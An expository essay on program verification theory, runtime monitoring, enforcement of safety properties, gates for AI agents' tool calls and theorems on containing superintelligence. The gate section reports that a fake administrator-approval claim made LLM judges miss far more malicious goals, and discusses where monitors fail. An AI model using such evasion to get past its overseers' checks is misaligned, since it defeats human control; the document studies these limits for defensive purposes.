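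In 1982, Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin studied when there are test data that demonstrate a program's correctness, and whether a machine can recognise or generate them. They related these questions to deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Under the first of Budd and Angluin's two notions of correctness, testing uses input-output examples as evidence that a program is equivalent to another that serves as its specification (Bergadano and Gunetti 1996).

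Suppose that P is a total program and that either P or one of finitely many total alternatives computes the function the programmer intended. Then some finite set of test inputs is enough to show whether P is correct. For each alternative not equivalent to P, the set contains one input on which the two programs differ. If P gives the intended output on all these inputs, none of those alternatives computes the intended function, so P is correct.

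But no machine can produce such a set for every P and every list of alternatives. If one could, we could give it P and a single alternative that always outputs 0, run both programs on the tests, and compare the results. That would decide the rule "always outputs 0" for total programs, which is not even confirmable. So the right test cases that Perlis wanted exist in this setting, but no general method can find them.

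### Proving that a bug exists

A failed test proves that a program has a bug, and anyone can confirm it by rerunning the test. In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, a computer scientist at Facebook and University College London, published *incorrectness logic*, a system of rules for proving that a program can reach a bad state. In *Program analysis* (2024), Bruni and Gori compare it with the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct.

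Both logics use a condition P on the variables before a piece of code c runs and a condition Q on the variables afterwards:

- Hoare's {P} c {Q} means that if c starts in a state that satisfies P and halts, the final state satisfies Q.
- O'Hearn's [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state that satisfies Q from some state that satisfies P.

In Hoare's logic, Q may therefore include states that c cannot reach. In O'Hearn's, Q may leave out states that c can reach, but c must be able to reach every state in Q.

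Let c be the instruction "if x is even and y is odd, set z to 42", and suppose that z is 11 at the start. Two statements about it are then true:

- {z = 11} c {z = 11 or z = 42}
- [z = 11] c [z = 42 and x is even and y is odd]

If a final value of 0 would be a fault, the statement in Hoare's logic proves that this fault never occurs. If 42 would be a fault, the statement in O'Hearn's logic proves that it can occur and identifies the values of x and y that cause it. The shorter statement [z = 11] c [z = 42] is false because it implies that c can end with z = 42 and x = 1, but z stays 11 when x is odd.

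A statement in O'Hearn's logic can also disprove a claim in the other logic. Suppose that a programmer claims {z = 11} c {z = 11}, meaning that if z starts at 11, it is still 11 whenever c finishes. O'Hearn's statement describes reachable states in which z is 42, so the claim is false. O'Hearn calls this inference the principle of denial.

The logics differ in how much of the program a proof has to cover. A proof that no fault occurs must cover every path through the code, although it can leave out details such as the exact value of a variable. A proof that a fault occurs needs only one path, but it must include the details along that path. Consider a program that sets x to 0, adds 1 to it any number of times, and then reports an error if x is 242. Following the path with 242 additions is enough to prove that the error can occur. An automatic tool that follows only the first ten rounds of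 each loop would miss this error, but any error it reported would be real.

This is useful to companies that need quick results. Bruni and Gori describe a setting with more than 100,000 code changes a week, where an overnight analysis delivers its warnings late and false alarms make developers lose confidence in it. The tools they discuss should report errors within 15 minutes and, under stated assumptions, raise no false alarms. In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) built an analyser called Pulse-X on these principles and used it to find real bugs in large programs, including 15 new ones.

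O'Hearn's logic deals with the claim that a program can reach a given bad state, which a run can confirm, and Hoare's with the claim that it cannot, which a run can refute. If Q describes infinitely many states, [P] c [Q] requires a run for each of them, and a search for those runs may never finish, but a single run is enough to demonstrate a bug.

The same applies when an AI model searches for bugs. If the model supplies an input that is supposed to crash a program, a developer can run the program on that input and see whether it crashes, without having to trust the model or understand how it found the input. If the model reports that a program has no bugs, no single run can confirm this, so the developer needs a proof.

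### Proving a loop correct

Dijkstra's notes contain a short argument of this kind. It concerns two instructions on the variables r and D (which he calls dd): halve D, and then, if D is no greater than r, subtract D from r. Repeating them is a way to compute remainders. To find the remainder when a is divided by d, a program starts with r = a and doubles d until it has a number D greater than a. It then works as follows:

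1. If D equals d, it outputs r and halts.
2. Otherwise it halves D.
3. If D is no greater than r, it subtracts D from r.
4. It returns to step 1.

For a = 100 and d = 7, D starts at 112. It then takes the values 56, 28, 14 and 7, while r becomes 44, 16, 2 and 2. The output is 2, which is correct because 100 = 14 × 7 + 2.

A remainder must be smaller than the divisor, so the program's output should always be less than d. This rule covers infinitely many pairs of a and d, so no set of test runs would establish it. We can prove it with an *invariant*, a condition that is true each time the program reaches step 1. The invariant here is that r is at least 0 and less than D.

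The invariant, that r is at least 0 and less than D, is true at the start because the program has chosen D to be greater than a. Suppose it is true at the beginning of some round. After the program halves D, r is less than twice the new D. If D is no greater than r, the program subtracts D from r, which leaves r at least 0 and less than D. If D is greater than r, the program leaves r alone, and the invariant is already true. So the invariant is true at the end of the round. When the program halts, D equals d, so r is less than d.

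The proof can be finite because the letters r and D stand for any numbers that satisfy the invariant, so the argument about one round applies to every round on every input. The invariant then holds after every round by mathematical induction, the principle that a statement true at the start and preserved by every step is always true. Dijkstra wrote that induction was the only pattern of reasoning he knew that could cope with loops.

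Someone has to find the invariant, which often differs from the rule. In the example, "r is less than d" is false at the start, when r is 100 and d is 7. The proof works because "r is less than D" is true throughout and becomes the rule at the end. No general method finds a suitable invariant for every compliant program, because it could be used to confirm compliance, which the theorem rules out.

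The program also halts on every input, since halving D eventually brings it back to d. Halting on every input is neither confirmable nor refutable in general, but this one-sentence argument proves it for this program.

Such proofs can be tedious. After a page-long proof that a simple search loop is correct, Dijkstra admitted that its pomp and length infuriated him. He did not expect programmers to write one for every such loop. In his view, a programmer who finds a familiar loop obviously correct is unconsciously relying on a theorem about loops of that form.

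### A compliant program that the verifier misses

A formal proof starts from fixed axioms and follows fixed rules, so a machine can check each step. It can therefore go through all texts in order and pick out the valid proofs. If the machine accepts a program once it finds a proof that the program never outputs 0, it eventually accepts every provably compliant program, so these programs form a semi-decidable set.

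If the proof system proves only true statements, the machine is a *sound verifier*, which means it never certifies a program that violates the rule. But the set of compliant programs is not semi-decidable, so some compliant programs have no proof in the system. Pérez-Acle points out that there must be infinitely many of them. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the verifier as a list, and the extended verifier would confirm every compliant program, which is impossible because the set is not semi-decidable.

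For any sound verifier, we can write down one of these programs, q. On any input, q goes through all possible certificates one at a time and runs the verifier's check to see whether each one shows that q never outputs 0. If a certificate passes, q outputs 0. Otherwise it tries the next. By Kleene's theorem, q can use its own code in this way.

If the verifier certified q, q would find the certificate and output 0, violating the rule despite being certified. A sound verifier therefore never certifies q, so q searches forever and never outputs 0. This means q complies with the rule without being certified.

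Anyone who knows that the verifier is sound can follow this argument and conclude that q complies. A programmer could then build a stronger verifier that also accepts q, but the same construction would produce another program that the new verifier misses. A sound proof system strong enough to carry out the argument also cannot prove its own soundness. If it did, it could prove that q complies, and q would find that proof and output 0.

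The missed program need not be much longer than the verifier. It consists of the verifier's code and search code whose length does not depend on the verifier, so Pérez-Acle gives the program's length as n + O(1), where n is the verifier's length and O(1) is a constant.

He also constructed q for four simple verifiers, with a forbidden operation in place of the output 0. One verifier accepts programs whose text does not contain the operation, and another accepts those that halt within 1,000 steps without performing it. The verifiers are 64 to 409 characters long, and the search adds 938 to 949 characters. Because the verifiers are shorter than that constant, q is roughly three to sixteen times as long as its verifier. No verifier certified its q, and no q performed the operation within 100,000 steps. The proof establishes that q never performs the operation, which the runs only illustrate.

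A gatekeeper would probably not regret rejecting q, because q contains code to break the rule and would run it if it found a certificate. But compliant programs without such code can also lack a proof, and the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture may be one of them.

### Complexity and provability

Pérez-Acle places his bound in the tradition of Gregory Chaitin, who published a related limit on formal proof in 1974. Chaitin's result concerns *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings of a million random bits have a complexity of about a million. But each sound formal system has a complexity threshold that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds, as Hasan (2026) recounts in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification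 via Kolmogorov Complexity*.

To see why, suppose the system could prove that some string has a complexity of more than 1,000,000 bits. A program could then go through all proofs until it found one of this kind and output the string in question. The program would have to contain the rules of the system, the instructions for the search and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write down. If the rules and instructions took 10,000 bits, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would output a string that supposedly requires more than 1,000,000. The proved statement would therefore be false, which is impossible if the system is sound.

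Chaitin's program and Pérez-Acle's q both contain a complete proof checker and search for a proof whose conclusion they would then contradict. Chaitin's result limits what the system can prove about the length of programs, and Pérez-Acle's limits what it can prove about their behaviour.

Hasan applies Chaitin's argument to the verification of AI systems. A string x encodes an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output satisfies the policy. One of his example policies is a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. He proves that, for every sufficiently large n, a sound formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x), and the complexity of x is greater than n". He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound.

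This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The combined statement is unprovable because of the claim about complexity, and the theorem would hold even if every string satisfied the policy. Suppose the policy requires a car to stop at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and x records how far away it stopped, along with a million bits of sensor noise. A verifier can certify every compliant case by comparing the recorded distance with 2 metres, however complex the noise is, even if it cannot prove that any of these cases is complex. A verifier has to miss compliant cases only if P itself is not confirmable, as with "never outputs 0", and even then the complexity of x is not the reason.

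Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output for a verifier to check. This can spare the verifier a search for the proof that would take far too long in practice. It does not let the verifier certify more in principle, since the verifier could have found the same proof by going through all texts in order.

### Code that comes with a proof

George Necula developed this idea for programs in the 1990s, under the name *proof-carrying code*. Someone who wants others to run a program sends it to them with a proof that it obeys their rules. The recipient runs a checker and accepts the program if the proof is valid. The check always halts, even if the program would run forever.

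The author can find the proof more easily, because they usually know why the program should work. For the remainder program, they could attach the invariant that r is at least 0 and less than D. The checker then only has to establish that the invariant is true at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the rule when the program halts. An invalid proof fails the check, so the recipient has to trust the checker but not the author. They also have to be sure that the formal version of the rule expresses what they want.

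Pérez-Acle notes that a recipient who accepts only programs with proofs will reject infinitely many compliant ones. One of these is q, which was built so that the proof system contains no proof of its compliance.

For a rule like "never outputs 0", however, the programmer can change the program instead, adding a check that inspects each output before it is released and loops forever if the output is 0. The new program is easy to prove compliant, whatever the rest of the code does. If the original program never outputs 0, the check has no effect, and both programs compute the same partial function. A verifier cannot certify every compliant program, but for each one it misses, it can certify another program with the same behaviour.

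## Safety, liveness and the monitoring of running programs

A check that inspects each output before release works while the program is running. Many programs, such as web servers, operating systems and AI agents that handle incoming requests, are meant to keep running and never reach a final output. A partial function records only the outputs of runs that halt, so it leaves out most of what such a program does. Requirements for these programs have to describe their behavior over time.

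In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided the requirements for programs made up of several processes that run at once into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. For ordinary programs, people already proved separately that a program never halts with a wrong result and that it halts. Lamport later recalled that he had to generalise both statements because few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to halt.

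Lamport's first example has one process that puts messages into a buffer and another that takes them out. The safety property is that no process adds a message to a full buffer or takes one from an empty buffer. He proved it using the invariant that the number of messages is always between 0 and the buffer's capacity. The proof works even if the computer runs only one of the two processes. A proof that every message eventually leaves the buffer would need a further assumption, because the process that takes messages out might never run.

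The word "safety" is technical here. "Never prints the letter e" is a safety property, and "the patient eventually receives the medicine" is not.

### Bad prefixes

Alpern and Schneider defined safety and liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They describe a run as an infinite sequence of states, which we can think of as a complete log. If the program halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of logs, and a program has the property if every log it can produce belongs to the set.

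A finite log is a *bad prefix* for a property if no continuation of it satisfies the property. The definitions are then:

- A property is a safety property if every log that violates it begins with a bad prefix.
- A property is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so that every finite log has some continuation that satisfies it.

A continuation can be any sequence of states, even one the program cannot produce. If a program has entered an endless loop, its log so far is still not a bad prefix for "the program halts", because a log could begin the same way and then end. Someone who reads the code may know that the program will never halt, but the log does not show this.

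A bad prefix is a finite witness of a violation, since nothing that happens later can undo it. It also shows when the violation became irreparable. Alpern and Schneider point out that the good event in a liveness property need not happen at any particular moment. For example, "this process makes progress infinitely often" requires infinitely many events, and no single one of them fulfils it.

### Five requirements on an agent's log

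The table applies these definitions to an AI agent whose log records requests, answers, backups, approvals and deletions.

| Requirement | Type | Can a finite log show a violation? | Can a finite log show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deletes a file without approval | Safety | Yes | No |
| Makes a backup at some point | Liveness | No | Yes |
| Answers every request | Liveness | No | No |
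| Answers every request within ten steps | Safety | Yes | No |
| Answers every request and never deletes a file without approval | Neither | Only if it contains an unapproved deletion | No |

The last two columns concern a single run. An agent that makes a backup today may not make one tomorrow, so a log of one compliant run does not establish that the agent always complies.

The requirement that an agent answer every request has no bad prefix, because the agent could always answer the outstanding requests next. Nor can anyone confirm compliance from a finite log, because another request may arrive and remain unanswered. If the agent must answer each request within ten steps, no continuation of the log can satisfy the requirement once a request has gone ten steps without an answer, so the requirement with the deadline is a safety property.

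However, the two requirements are not equivalent. An agent that takes one step to answer its first request, two steps to answer its second and so on answers every request, but it eventually misses any fixed deadline. A deadline also requires a log that keeps recording time when the agent does nothing. If the log contained only the agent's actions, an agent that hung after a request would add no more entries, and the log would never reach the tenth step.

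### Splitting a requirement in two

The last requirement in the table combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is such a combination. Given a property P, their proof constructs a safety property S and a liveness property L such that a log satisfies P exactly when it satisfies both S and L.

Let S contain every log that has no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property, because any log outside S has a bad prefix, and every other log with that prefix is also outside S. Let L contain every log that satisfies P and every log outside S. The logs in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P, because every log that satisfies P belongs to both sets and all the other logs in L are outside S.

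L is a liveness property because every finite log has a continuation in L. If a log has a continuation that satisfies P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, it is a bad prefix for P, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

Alpern and Schneider note that one proves a property's safety part by finding an invariant and its liveness part by showing that some quantity cannot decrease forever. The proof of Dijkstra's remainder program needed both, an invariant to show that the output is correct and the repeated halving of D to show that the program halts. In a later report, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), Alpern and Schneider carried out this decomposition for properties given by Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite sequences.

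Requiring several safety properties together always gives a safety property, but the same is not true of liveness. If there are at least two possible states, a and b, every property P is equivalent to requiring two liveness properties together. The first is P with the addition of all logs that contain only a's from some point on. This is a liveness property because any finite log can continue with a's forever. The second is built the same way with b's. No log can end in both ways, so only the logs in P satisfy both properties. A list of requirements may therefore forbid a deletion even though no finite log violates any single requirement on the list. According to a footnote in the 1985 paper, the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason.

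### Finite records as open sets

Plotkin also supplied the mathematical setting for Alpern and Schneider's proof. A *topology* on a collection of objects specifies which sets of those objects are *open*. For logs, each basic open set consists of all the logs that begin with a given finite record, and every other open set is a union of basic ones. So a set of logs is open if every log in it has a finite beginning that is enough to establish that the log belongs to the set.

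The logs that violate a safety property form an open set, because each one has a bad prefix. The safety property is therefore a *closed* set, the complement of an open set. A liveness property is a *dense* set, meaning that it overlaps every non-empty open set.

The Rice–Shapiro theorem uses the same construction with finite functions in place of finite logs. A basic open set contains all the partial functions that extend a given finite function. For sets of numbers that a program can output, Korovina and Kudinov state the theorem in these terms: a property is confirmable exactly when it is *effectively open*, which means that it is a union of basic open sets from a list that a machine can print. A property that is not open is therefore not confirmable, whatever procedure one uses. (Friedberg's example is an exception for programs that are guaranteed to produce an output at every step.)

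The topologies on logs and on partial functions differ in one respect. A log always continues, so anyone who waits for the third entry will learn whether it is a deletion. The set of logs whose third entry is a deletion is therefore open, and so is its complement. A partial function may have no value on input 3, and nobody can learn this by waiting, so the set of functions that output 5 on input 3 is open but its complement is not. More violations can be detected under the assumption that time always moves on and that the log records it.

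### Violations that no machine can recognise

An open set is not always effectively open, so for some safety properties no machine can detect every violation. Suppose an agent writes programs for customers under the rule "never sends a program that runs forever on input 0". This rule is a safety property, because the agent breaks it when it sends such a program, and the log up to that moment is a bad prefix. But a procedure that recognised all the bad prefixes would confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible, so someone with the complete record of a violation may still be unable to establish that it is one.

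A monitor can eventually detect every violation of the rule "never sends a program that outputs 0 on some input", because the rule's bad prefixes are semi-decidable. It reads the agent's log, dovetails the runs of each sent program on all inputs, and raises the alarm when a run outputs 0. The alarm may come years after the agent sent the program.

### Three verdicts

Software that checks a run against a requirement as the run unfolds is called a *monitor*. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, constructed monitors for requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

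- "true" if every continuation of the log satisfies the requirement;
- "false" if no continuation satisfies it;
- "inconclusive" otherwise.

In one example from Bauer and colleagues, a C++ program must not start a new thread before it has finished initialising. The monitor's verdict begins as "inconclusive". It changes to "false" if a thread starts first and to "true" if initialisation finishes first. Monitoring can then stop, because no later event will alter the verdict. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to classify the log as satisfactory or unsatisfactory before either event had happened, which they consider misleading.

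A formula in this logic refers to a fixed number of yes-or-no facts about each state, so a machine with finitely many states can track everything relevant about the log. The formula's bad prefixes are therefore always recognisable, unlike those of the rules about programs sent to customers. The monitor reports a violation as early as the log permits. In the worst case, its number of states grows as fast as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of specifications from practice, the monitors that could give a definite verdict had roughly as many states as their formulas had symbols.

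### Requirements that no monitor can settle

That collection contained 97 usable formulas. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state with the verdict "inconclusive", so it could never report anything else.

A simple example is "the agent saves its work infinitely often". Any finite log, whether it contains no saves or a million, could be followed by infinitely many saves or by none, so a monitor cannot confirm or refute the property however long it waits. "Answers every request" is similar. Both have the same form as "halts on every input", because they require some later step for every moment or every request.

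Allowing the monitor to revise its answer doesn't help, for the same reason as with "halts on every input". For any monitor, there is a log in which the agent saves exactly when the monitor's latest answer is "no", so if the answer ever stops changing, the final answer is wrong.

In 2006, Pnueli and Zaks defined a requirement as *monitorable* after a given log if some continuation of the log would lead to a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues adopt this definition and call a requirement simply monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible after every finite log. All safety properties are monitorable. So are all properties for which every compliant log has a finite beginning that establishes compliance, such as "makes a backup at some point".

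Even when a verdict always remains possible, it may never come. We can read a formula from Bauer and colleagues as requiring that an agent either do nothing but read and write until a supervisor closes the session, or read forever. The monitor reports "true" if the supervisor closes the session after the agent has only read and written, and "false" if the agent deletes something before then. One of these events can always still happen, so the requirement is monitorable. If the agent reads forever, it complies, and if it writes forever, it doesn't, but the monitor reports "inconclusive" forever in both cases. For a safety property, endless "inconclusive" verdicts would at least mean that the run complies.

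Researchers disagree about how strict the definition of a monitorable property should be. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* discusses the requirement that a failure never occurs and that success eventually follows. This requirement is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because at any point in a run a failure could still occur and would prove a violation. It is not monitorable under stricter definitions, which accept only certain safety properties, because a run that neither fails nor succeeds violates the requirement, but no finite part of the run shows this. Which definition suits a user depends on whether they need the monitor to catch every violation or only some.

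### Stopping a violation before it happens

Reporting a file's deletion does not restore the file, so Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that halt a program before it breaks a rule. He found that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must halt every run that would violate the rule and leave compliant runs alone. If it halts a program that could still comply, it may be interrupting a compliant run. So every violating run must contain a step after which compliance is impossible, and the monitor must halt the program just before that step.

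Not all safety properties can be enforced in this way. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by requiring that the monitor be able to decide whether a log complies, and by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can prevent a deletion but can only observe the passage of time. If an agent has to answer within ten steps, the deadline lets the monitor detect a missing answer at the tenth step, but the monitor cannot prevent this failure, because halting the agent at the ninth step would not produce an answer.

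*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring a program with analysing it before it runs and with rewriting it. An analysis must accept or reject every program in finite time, so it can enforce only decidable policies. A monitor must eventually detect any violation, so it can enforce a policy only if the programs that violate the policy form a semi-decidable set. A rewriter replaces each program with one that complies, and if the original already complied, the replacement must behave the same way. Adding the check that loops forever instead of releasing a 0 is a rewriting of this kind. It enforces "never outputs 0", although no analysis can decide which programs obey that rule.

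Monitors cannot enforce every policy in the class that earlier work by Schneider and Viswanathan had assigned to them. Hamlen and colleagues proved that monitors can enforce exactly those policies in the class that program rewriting can also enforce.

The rule "never sends a program that outputs 0 on some input" illustrates the gap between detecting violations and preventing them. Suppose a rewriter could enforce this rule. For any program p, we could write an agent that sends p and stops, then rewrite that agent. The rewritten agent would still have to send p if p never outputs 0, and withhold it otherwise. Running the rewritten agent until it sends p would therefore confirm that p never outputs 0, which no general procedure can do. This holds even if the rewritten agent has unlimited time before it acts, so a slower, more careful check would not solve the problem.

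### Gates for an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts on the world through tools that send email, transfer money or edit files. Developers often place a gate in front of the tools, which inspects each action before it takes effect. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, examined which policies such a gate can enforce. The running example is an assistant that may send emails and transfer money under three policies:

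- It never sends personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed sum to any recipient in one day.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

A gate enforces a policy in Ray's sense if it prevents every violation and never alters a run that complies. If at least one run satisfies the policy, a computable gate can enforce it exactly when the policy is a safety property and a machine can decide whether a finite log of actions is still free of violations. The gate then blocks each action that would complete a bad prefix. Blocking is always acceptable in this model, because an action that never happens cannot add a violation to the log.

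This makes some requirements easier to enforce than one might expect. Suppose the agent must close a support ticket within ten actions of opening it. After nine other actions, the gate can block everything except closing the ticket. If the agent never tries to close it, the gate blocks every later action, and the run counts as compliant even though the ticket stays open.

No gate can enforce the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may alter a run in which the confirmation would have come. A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce the policy by keeping each payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then releasing both. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described these more powerful monitors in 2005. They don't help when the agent needs the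 result of the payment before it can continue.

Ray also considers whether the author of a set of rules can find out if the rules ever prohibit anything. This is undecidable if the rules can increase and decrease two counters and compare them with zero, because two such counters are enough to simulate any program. A gate could still easily apply these rules to each action in turn. The question becomes decidable for a more limited language in which counters only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. This language is enough for daily limits and for revoking access.

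All these results assume that the gate has correct information about everything the policy depends on. The gate can easily add up transfers, but to determine whether an email contains personal data it must rely on a fallible judge, usually another AI model. If the judge misses a fraction β of violations and its errors are independent, at least one of H attempted violations gets through with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ. For a judge that misses 1%, this is about 63% after 100 attempts.

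A developer can make the judge stricter until it misses few enough violations, but it will then block more legitimate actions. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary tasks and 35 malicious goals. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to do so, because Ray calibrated the judges on half of the data at a time, which left at most 18 malicious examples. The standard calculation counts one additional, unseen example as a miss, so 18 examples cannot support a guarantee below 1 in 19, or 5.3%. A guarantee of 10% was possible, but the judge for which Ray reports figures, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

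Such guarantees also depend on nobody trying to mislead the judge. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already given approval, the share of malicious goals missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

In a further experiment, Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate. Without one, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes. With the strictest gate they succeeded in 4, but this gate intervened in 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18% of its tasks, down from 25%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. An agent may try something else after the gate blocks an action, so recordings of it running without a gate are not enough to establish how it will behave with one.

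### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements depend on what a program would have done in other circumstances, so they are not properties of individual logs. Suppose an agent knows whether a patient has a certain illness and must write a report that does not reveal it. A report that recommends rest may be harmless if the agent would have recommended rest either way, but it reveals the secret if the agent would have recommended exercise to a healthy patient. The same log can therefore come from an agent that keeps the secret or from one that leaks it, and a monitor that sees only that log cannot tell which.

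The witness of such a leak is a pair of runs that have the same public inputs but different secrets and produce different reports. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the name *hyperproperties* for requirements on the whole set of runs that a program can produce. They extended the definition of safety to hyperproperties by requiring that each violation show in a finite set of finite logs, which together serve as the bad prefix. Two logs may be enough to show that a secret has leaked, but a violation of a requirement on the average response time over all runs may not show in any finite number of logs, because the remaining runs can shift the average.

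A tester can look for a leak by running two copies of a program with different secrets and comparing what they publish. Both copies must receive the same random numbers, since otherwise their reports may differ by chance. A gate in front of a deployed agent cannot make this comparison because it observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule about a single run, such as "publishes nothing after reading the patient's record". This rule is a safety property and prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless report the agent would have written after reading the record.

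Two runs are enough to expose a leak only if they publish different values at the same place in the report. Pérez-Acle also counts it as a leak when one run publishes less than the other, and under that definition neither secrecy nor its breach is confirmable. If one run has published ten lines and the other only nine, the tester cannot rule out that the second run will still publish its tenth.

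## Theorems about containing and admitting AI programs, 2021 to 2026

A gate checks an AI agent's actions one at a time while the agent runs. Another approach is to check beforehand whether a system will ever do harm, and run it only if it won't. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that such a check is impossible for a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. The argument reached a wider public in 2021, when they published it under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the article, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan calls the containment algorithm unusable.

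### A program that does harm if another program halts

The proof assumes a programming language with an instruction that harms humans and takes finite time. It then follows the proof that "never outputs 0" is not confirmable, with this instruction in place of the output 0. For any program M and input w, a new program simulates M on w and executes the instruction if M halts. The simulation has no effect on the outside world, so the new program does harm exactly when M halts on w. Therefore, no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will do harm.

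Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that harm is undecidable. Their construction also shows that no general procedure can confirm harmlessness, because the program they construct is harmless exactly when M runs forever. A tester can still confirm harm by running the program in isolation and waiting for the harmful instruction, but this requires a definition of harm that a machine can apply and the input that the program will receive in reality. Alfonseca and colleagues take this input to be the state of the world, which no tester could supply in full.

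"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The paper's control algorithm first determines whether a run will do harm, then allows or disables the whole run. The theorem shows that no such algorithm exists, but it does not rule out stopping the harm when it is about to happen. As with "never outputs 0", a monitor that replaces the harmful instruction with an endless loop makes every program in the proof's construction harmless and leaves harmless runs unchanged. In practice, harmful actions are hard to recognise, a problem the proof avoids by giving harm its own instruction.

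To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can simulate any program on any input. If a machine really executes whatever program it receives, including any harmful instructions, no procedure can decide for every input whether this one machine will do harm. But a machine could simulate every program in isolation from the outside world, as the construction itself does with M, and never do harm.

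Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification, which proves particular programs correct, cannot help with a superintelligence. They say that verification methods work only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language that can express every computation. However, a program written in such a language can still be proved correct. Dijkstra's remainder program, for example, is written in a language that allows endless loops, and a short argument shows that it always halts with a correct result.

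### The reply from Cambridge

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* on its website. The reply accepts the theorem but disputes its consequences for AI safety. It argues that although no procedure can predict what every program will do, engineers only need to predict what their own programs will do. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

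Designers can also make their programs easier to verify. According to CSER, even an AI system that surpassed humans at all their usual tasks would not need to run arbitrary programs, and its designers could build it not to. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they do only the calculations they have a reason to do.

The reply shows that the theorem does not rule out proofs about advanced AI systems, but it does not show that anyone can find them. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk. Some AI agents also write and run programs that the agents' designers cannot examine in advance, so a proof would have to be about the environment in which those programs run.

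An example from Alfonseca and colleagues supports CSER's distinction between all programs and particular ones. They compare containment to the search for *busy beavers*, very small programs that halt after writing as many symbols as possible. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but the case of programs with five internal states has been solved. In 2016, the record for that size was 4,098 symbols, written in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 programs had neither halted nor been proved to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a machine-checked proof that all the remaining programs run forever, which confirmed that 4,098 is the maximum.

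### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems that always halt. They assume the existence of a *judge*, a program that receives a system's input and output and approves or rejects the output. They call a system aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. No procedure can decide this for arbitrary systems, so they recommend starting with components proven to be aligned and combining them in ways that preserve alignment.

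The simplest example Melo and colleagues give is a neural network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so the network always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a machine can run it on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each output. This takes about a million runs for 20 bits, but a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits and would require about 10²³⁶ runs. They therefore call the problem decidable but intractable.

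The method depends on the fixed input length as well as on halting. Melo and colleagues write more generally that if halting is decidable for a system, its other properties are too, but this is false when there are infinitely many possible inputs. For example, "never outputs 0" is not confirmable even for programs that always halt.

If two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts too, but other guarantees may be lost when programs are combined. Suppose a judge approves a medical program's output if it differs from the dose the doctor entered by at most 1 milligram. Two programs may each satisfy this rule, yet running one on the other's output can change the dose by 2 milligrams. Someone therefore has to prove that each way of combining components preserves the property in question.

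Melo and colleagues also suggest a method that avoids testing every input. The system applies the judge to each output before releasing it and substitutes an approved default if the judge rejects it. Every released output is therefore acceptable to the judge, whatever the network produces. This is similar to the check that loops forever instead of releasing a 0, except that the user always receives an answer. The network has to halt for this to work, because otherwise the judge has no output to examine. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

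Language models and agents run in loops, which may prevent a system from halting. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, so developers set a maximum length in case it never does. An agent program calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may also continue forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of rounds.

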